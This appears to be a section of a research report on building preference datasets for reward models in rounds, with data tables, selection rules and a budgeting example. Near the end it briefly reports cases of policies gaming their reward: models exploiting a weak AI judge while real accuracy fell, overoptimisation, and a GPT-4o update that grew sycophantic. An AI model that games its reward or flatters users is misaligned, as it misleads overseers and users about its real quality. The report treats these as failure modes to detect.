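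Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the study can't measure how many errors each method found or how many good labels it discarded. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and a rise in the average score would not reveal that loss. Running the whole committee on Anthropic's data took only six hours or less on four GPUs, and the GPT-4o method cost only about $350.

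The table below compares these metrics with the audits, repeated questions and dataset measures from earlier sections.

| Metric | What it detects | What it needs | Evidence that it predicts a better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, corrected for chance | Unclear instructions, careless or divided annotators | Two or more labels on some pairs | Little; reward models can learn well from labels that conflict |
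| Repeated items | Answers with no settled view behind them | The same annotator judging the same item twice | Not yet tested on policies |
| Feature audit | Unwanted preferences and gaps in coverage | Stored pairs and an AI model to describe them | Correcting flagged labels improved a reward model; no policy tested |
| Gain from more data, tolerance of flipped labels, similarity of responses | Redundant, fragile or uninformative data | Several reward-model training runs, or embeddings | Tested on reward models only |
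| Accuracy on a general benchmark | Very bad reward models | A public set of checked answers | Strong for best-of-16; weak for PPO |
| Accuracy on a benchmark matched to the use | Errors on the requests that matter | New pairs that resemble real use | Fairly strong in two studies, with 9 and 17 policies |
| Reward variance | Scores too close together to teach quickly | Responses from the current policy, but no labels | Strong for early gains, in a study of six reward models |
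| Soundness of reasons | Correct choices made for bad reasons | A judge that explains its choices, and reference explanations | Suggestive, from two judges with similar accuracy |
| Calibration error | Overconfidence | Reliable held-out labels | Little; the error can fall when labels get worse |
| Disagreement with a committee of reward models | Wrong labels, poor prompts and pairs of bad responses | Several reward models from other sources | Removing flagged pairs helped consistently on two datasets and unevenly on two others |

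## How to run collection in rounds guided by measurements

A developer who spends the whole labelling budget at once can measure the dataset's faults but has no money left to correct them. Collecting in rounds avoids this and keeps the reward model up to date with the policy, whose responses change during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) therefore treats preference data as something a developer keeps producing with the current policy rather than a fixed collection to clean.

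### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* is the fullest recent account of repeated collection. It describes 15 versions of Meta's model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In part of the work, annotators chatted with a character and chose between two responses at each turn. Meta retrained its reward model as new batches of choices arrived, then tested each version of the reward model on every batch. The table shows the percentage of choices each version predicted correctly; guessing would score 50%.

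| Latest batch in the training data | September 2024 choices | October choices | November choices | December choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model was no better than guessing on choices made less than a month later. Adding October's batch fixed this for October's choices but hardly helped with November's. When annotators judged finished conversations instead, the September model's accuracy started higher but fell further, from 72.5% to between 56% and 58%. Users and product features may have changed along with the policy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Some of the gain on each new batch could also be memorisation, if the test and training choices overlapped.

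New batches did not reduce performance on old ones. Meta credits this to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant, so that labels from different months did not contradict each other. A developer who rewrites the instructions between rounds may have to relabel or drop some earlier pairs.

Fresh prompts also helped. Meta trained one copy of a model on recent conversations and another on conversations with older versions. In a test on users, the first copy raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, by 10.6% relative to the second.

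### Rounds in practice

Developers have collected data this way for years. In 2022, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human feedback. Meta gathered comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches in 2023, and ran six rounds of collection and training for Llama 3 in 2024.

Meta produced about one version a month of the model behind its characters. For each version, it sampled users' conversations under fixed rules, such as taking no more than 3% from any one character, and had annotators compare responses. It then trained a reward model and a policy, and tested the result on some users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it released after launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on the depth measure. This is good evidence that collecting data in rounds can move a model towards a target, but things that are bad for users can also engage them.

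The twelfth version was the exception. The reward model scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Engagement depth then fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that it had overoptimised, and now tries to keep a new version's reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. These limits come largely from one failure, so other developers would need to find their own limits.

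How often to retrain is a separate choice. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules. Offline training collects every label on the starting model's responses. Periodic training trains a new policy at intervals, here every 25,600 labels, and then collects labels on its responses. Online training adjusts the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Shorter periods improve performance, but they also take more compute because periodic training starts both models afresh each time.

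With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best online method matched offline training on 200,000. Frequent updating explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the method also chose informative responses and included a small adjustment that stopped performance from collapsing. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so the experiment did not include the delays and misread instructions that occur with human annotators.

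### Skywork-Reward-V2

Developers can also use rounds to clean up existing preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of them. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

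Before anyone judged a pair, a language model wrote notes on it: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for choosing. Annotators corrected the notes and decided on the label. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final decision was theirs. The project called these human-verified labels "gold". It then repeated three steps eight times:

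1. Train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. Look for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model found difficult. A gold pair it got wrong brought in eight similar pairs, one it got right with 60% confidence brought in four, and one it got right with 90% confidence brought in one.
3. Ask several AI judges to label the new pairs, after showing them similar gold pairs with the human answers.

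People therefore influenced many labels they never saw. These rounds covered fewer than a million pairs, and an automatic filter handled the rest using a second reward model trained only on gold labels. The filter kept a pair if the original label agreed with that model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the rounds.

The researchers tested the value of human guidance on an earlier version of the data. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score.

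| Treatment of the pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI judges and a reward model | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels flipped and added back | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points by the last round, or 8.5 when both versions also used flipped labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

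Flipping rejected labels helped here, whereas Yeh and Li usually found it worse than removing the pairs. The filter's accuracy may explain the difference. When people checked a sample of the flipped pairs, they agreed with 92% of the flips, compared with only 60% when two ordinary reward models did the filtering.

How annotators worked also made a large difference. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels made with the notes raised it to 72.1, and labels made with search engines, AI tools and the full instructions raised it to 74.2. Each group of labels covered different pairs, which could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may not be real. About three-quarters of the pairs had a fairly objective answer, and tools should help most on such pairs.

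These gains carried over to policies. A Llama 3.1 model averaged 40.9 on four tests when trained against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained against an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters. A Qwen 2.5 model averaged 52.3 with the new reward model and 49.0 with the older one.

Human guidance may matter less as AI judges improve. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the project added stronger ones near the end. A panel of all the judges scored 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished reward model. A developer repeating the project with late-2026 models might get more from the judges alone, but would still have to check them against human judgments.

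### Choosing which pairs to label

Skywork's search for difficult pairs is a simple form of active learning, in which earlier labels guide the choice of what to label next. Liu and colleagues connect this with experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies how to get the most information from a limited number of observations. Choosing the pairs on which the reward model's predictions are least certain has done badly in recent experiments, though it is the obvious approach.

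*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 language models to answer each prompt. A group of small reward models predicted every answer's score, and the spread of their predictions showed how uncertain each score was. A selection rule then picked one pair of answers per prompt for an AI judge to label, and the new labels improved the next predictions.

The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair of answers whose scores could plausibly differ the most. Suppose the reward models predict a score of 2.0 ± 0.5 for answer A, 0.5 ± 0.3 for B and 1.0 ± 1.0 for C. The predicted gap between A and B is larger than the one between A and C, but A could beat C by as much as 2.5 and B by only 2.3, so the rule chooses A and C. It favours clear contrasts while still testing answers whose predicted scores are uncertain.

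The researchers used DPO to train the same Tülu 3 model on pairs chosen by each rule:

| How the pairs were chosen | Gain on four tests of the policy | Gain in a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |
| One high and one low score, drawn from the predictions | 12.7 points | 31.2 points |

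With the two gap-based rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match the score from the full original dataset. Over half of DeltaUCB's gain for the policy came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. The method reduces labeling but not computation, because all 30 models have to answer every prompt.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the current policy writes both responses. Their selection rule picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in the policy's own DPO scores. This raised win rates no more than random selection did, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. However, it did prevent some runs of one weak model from losing general ability.

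The difference may come from how much the available responses vary in quality. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good answers and some very bad ones, so choosing the right two matters a lot. A single policy's answers are more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. Melikidze and colleagues also used separate reward models to predict the gaps in quality, which may have been more accurate than using the policy's own scores.

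Newer proposals aim to save labels in other ways. *AERO* (2026) tries to reduce queries by choosing which prompts need feedback, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee on how many labels its method needs. The guarantee would be most useful in fields such as medicine, where each label takes an expert's time.

A developer should therefore compare a selection rule with random choice on a small batch before relying on it. Whatever the result, some pairs should still be chosen at random. Selected pairs are unusually clear or unusually difficult, so agreement on them is a poor estimate of agreement in general. A rule that selects pairs with large predicted gaps can also miss preferences that the reward model has not yet learned.

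### A loop for collecting preference data

The loop below is a synthesis of these practices and the measurements in earlier sections. In each round, a developer would:

1. Write down the target behaviours, and have experts label a test set that covers them. Nobody trains on this set, and annotators never see its answers.
2. Sample responses from the current policy, along with some from other models to add variety.
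3. Audit how the paired responses differ before paying for labels, and add pairs for any contrast that is missing, such as accuracy against flattery.
4. Collect the labels, allowing annotators to answer "equally good" or "both bad". Record who gave each label, give some pairs to a second annotator, and show some pairs to the same annotator again several days later.
5. Measure the labels and a reward model trained on them.
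6. Choose a remedy for the most serious fault and try it on a small batch.
7. Retrain the reward model and the policy.
8. Have people who did not label the training data judge the new policy's answers to fresh prompts.

Experts write the test set first so that the developer cannot redefine success to suit the results. The target behaviours stay the same from round to round unless the developer openly changes them.

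### Matching the remedy to the fault

The measurements are useful only if different readings lead to different actions:

| Reading | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators often reverse their own answers | A confusing task, or no settled preference | Rewrite the task and allow ties |
| Annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | Different criteria or values | Clarify the criteria; if the values differ, decide whose judgment should count |
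| Accuracy hardly rises between a quarter of the labels and all of them | More pairs of the same kind add little | Change the prompts or the responses |
| An unwanted feature, such as flattery, predicts the choices | A bias that annotators share | Relabel the affected pairs with better instructions or tools |
| Many pairs get the label "both bad" | Poor prompts, or tasks the policy can't do | Repair the prompts, or supply good answers to imitate |
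| The reward model does well on old responses but badly on new ones | The policy has changed | Label fresh responses |
| The reward rises but people don't prefer the new answers | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier version and train less |
| The labels and reward model look sound but the policy doesn't improve | A fault outside the preference data | Change the algorithm, its settings or the starting model |

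The test for a flat learning curve follows Shen and colleagues, who suggest that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much the full dataset adds over a random 10–25% of it. A flat curve can also come from very noisy labels, so the developer should check the repeated items before replacing the prompts. If annotators contradict themselves on a third of those items, new prompts will probably produce equally unreliable labels.

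Relabelling won't remove every unwanted habit either. Meta tried hiding emojis from its reward model so that the policy would get no reward for using them. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. Those turns were part of the prompts, so Meta began to clean the prompts as well.

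### A budget of 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels. One invented way of dividing them is:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Test set: 500 pairs, each judged by two experts | 1,000 |
| One label on each of 6,800 training pairs | 6,800 |
| A second annotator's label on 500 of those pairs | 500 |
| The same annotator's second label on 300 pairs | 300 |
| Comparisons between the new policy and the previous one | 1,400 |

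If the two annotators agree on 73% of the 500 double-labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{500}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points. The true rate of agreement is therefore probably between 69% and 77%. Halving the margin would take 2,000 double-labelled pairs.

That precision applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 50 of the 500 pairs concern medicine, the margin for those pairs is about 12 points, too wide to show whether medical questions have a problem of their own. A developer worried about one subject should double-label more pairs on it, then reduce their weight when calculating the overall figure.

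Splitting the budget into rounds also makes each measurement less precise. With four rounds, each would have 125 double-labelled pairs and a margin of error of about 8 points. With two, each would have 250 pairs and a margin of 5.5 points. Two rounds are probably enough for a budget this small, because a developer using four would often be reacting to random variation.

### When to stop

Before each round, the developer should decide on the smallest improvement that would justify its cost. Suppose this is a 55% win rate for the new policy against the previous one, with ties counted as half a win. Two rounds allow 700 comparisons each, so the margin is about 3.7 points. The result then points to one of three decisions:

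- At 54%, the likely range is 50.3% to 57.7%. The policy has improved, perhaps by enough, so another round is reasonable.
- At 51%, the range is 47.3% to 54.7%. Even the top of the range falls short, so the developer should stop buying labels of this kind.
- At 52%, the range is 48.3% to 55.7%, which settles nothing. The developer should compare the two policies on more prompts before paying for more training labels.

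After a poor result, the developer should try a remedy based on the measurements, such as new prompts or clearer instructions, before ending the collection. If that doesn't help, the money should go to another part of training. The developer also shouldn't release a policy that has got worse on any target behaviour, such as honesty, even if people prefer its answers on average. OpenAI's user test of the GPT-4o update, for example, gave a favourable result even though the model had become more sycophantic.

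*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests a similar rule for very large datasets: stop when another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than about 0.3 points. This rule is easier to apply because it doesn't require training a new policy, but a higher benchmark score doesn't always lead to a better policy.

### Where the loop could fail

The loop is expensive for a small project. In the example, 3,200 of the 10,000 labels go to measurement instead of training. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, each doubling of a dataset added 0.2 to 0.5 points, which suggests that losing those labels would lower the score by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. The loss could be greater here, because their datasets were much larger and small ones may benefit more from extra pairs. Repeated training and expert time add to the expense, and there are delays between rounds. For a narrow task with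 clear answers, a developer might do better to label one batch carefully and stop.

Metrics can also become misleading when teams treat them as targets. Suppose annotators agree on 73% of all pairs but only 53% of the hardest fifth. Dropping those pairs would raise agreement to 78% without improving any labels, and the model would get no guidance on the hardest questions. Paying annotators according to how often they agree would encourage them to guess what others will say.

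A policy can also exploit a metric. When Oh and colleagues trained models with a weak AI judge, some of them won over 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. The expert test set gives some protection, but a developer who uses it to choose between versions in every round will gradually fit the model to it. It would help to replace some of its items each round and keep one part unused until the end.

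Repeated filtering can remove minority views. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. If each round of filtering discards half of the minority's remaining labels, the majority's share rises to 82% after one round and 90% after two. The score difference grows from 0.85 to 2.2, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that its strict guidelines may miss minority preferences, and its annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. A developer can watch for this by checking who gave the discarded labels and asking some of those people to judge the pairs again.

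The most important weakness is that nobody has tested the whole loop in a controlled trial. The Skywork researchers compared versions of their filtering over eight rounds, but considered it infeasible to test every component across the full process because each round depended on the last and annotation was slow. Meta's user tests compared finished versions that differed in data, algorithms and features such as image generation.

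A fair trial would give three teams the same starting model and the same budget. The first would collect all its labels at the start. The second would collect fresh labels in rounds without changing its methods, and the third would collect in rounds and adjust its methods based on the measurements. Independent judges would compare the three resulting policies without knowing which team produced each one. Simulated annotators would make the trial affordable, but they could test only some of the remedies, because they don't reproduce human fatigue or confusion over instructions.
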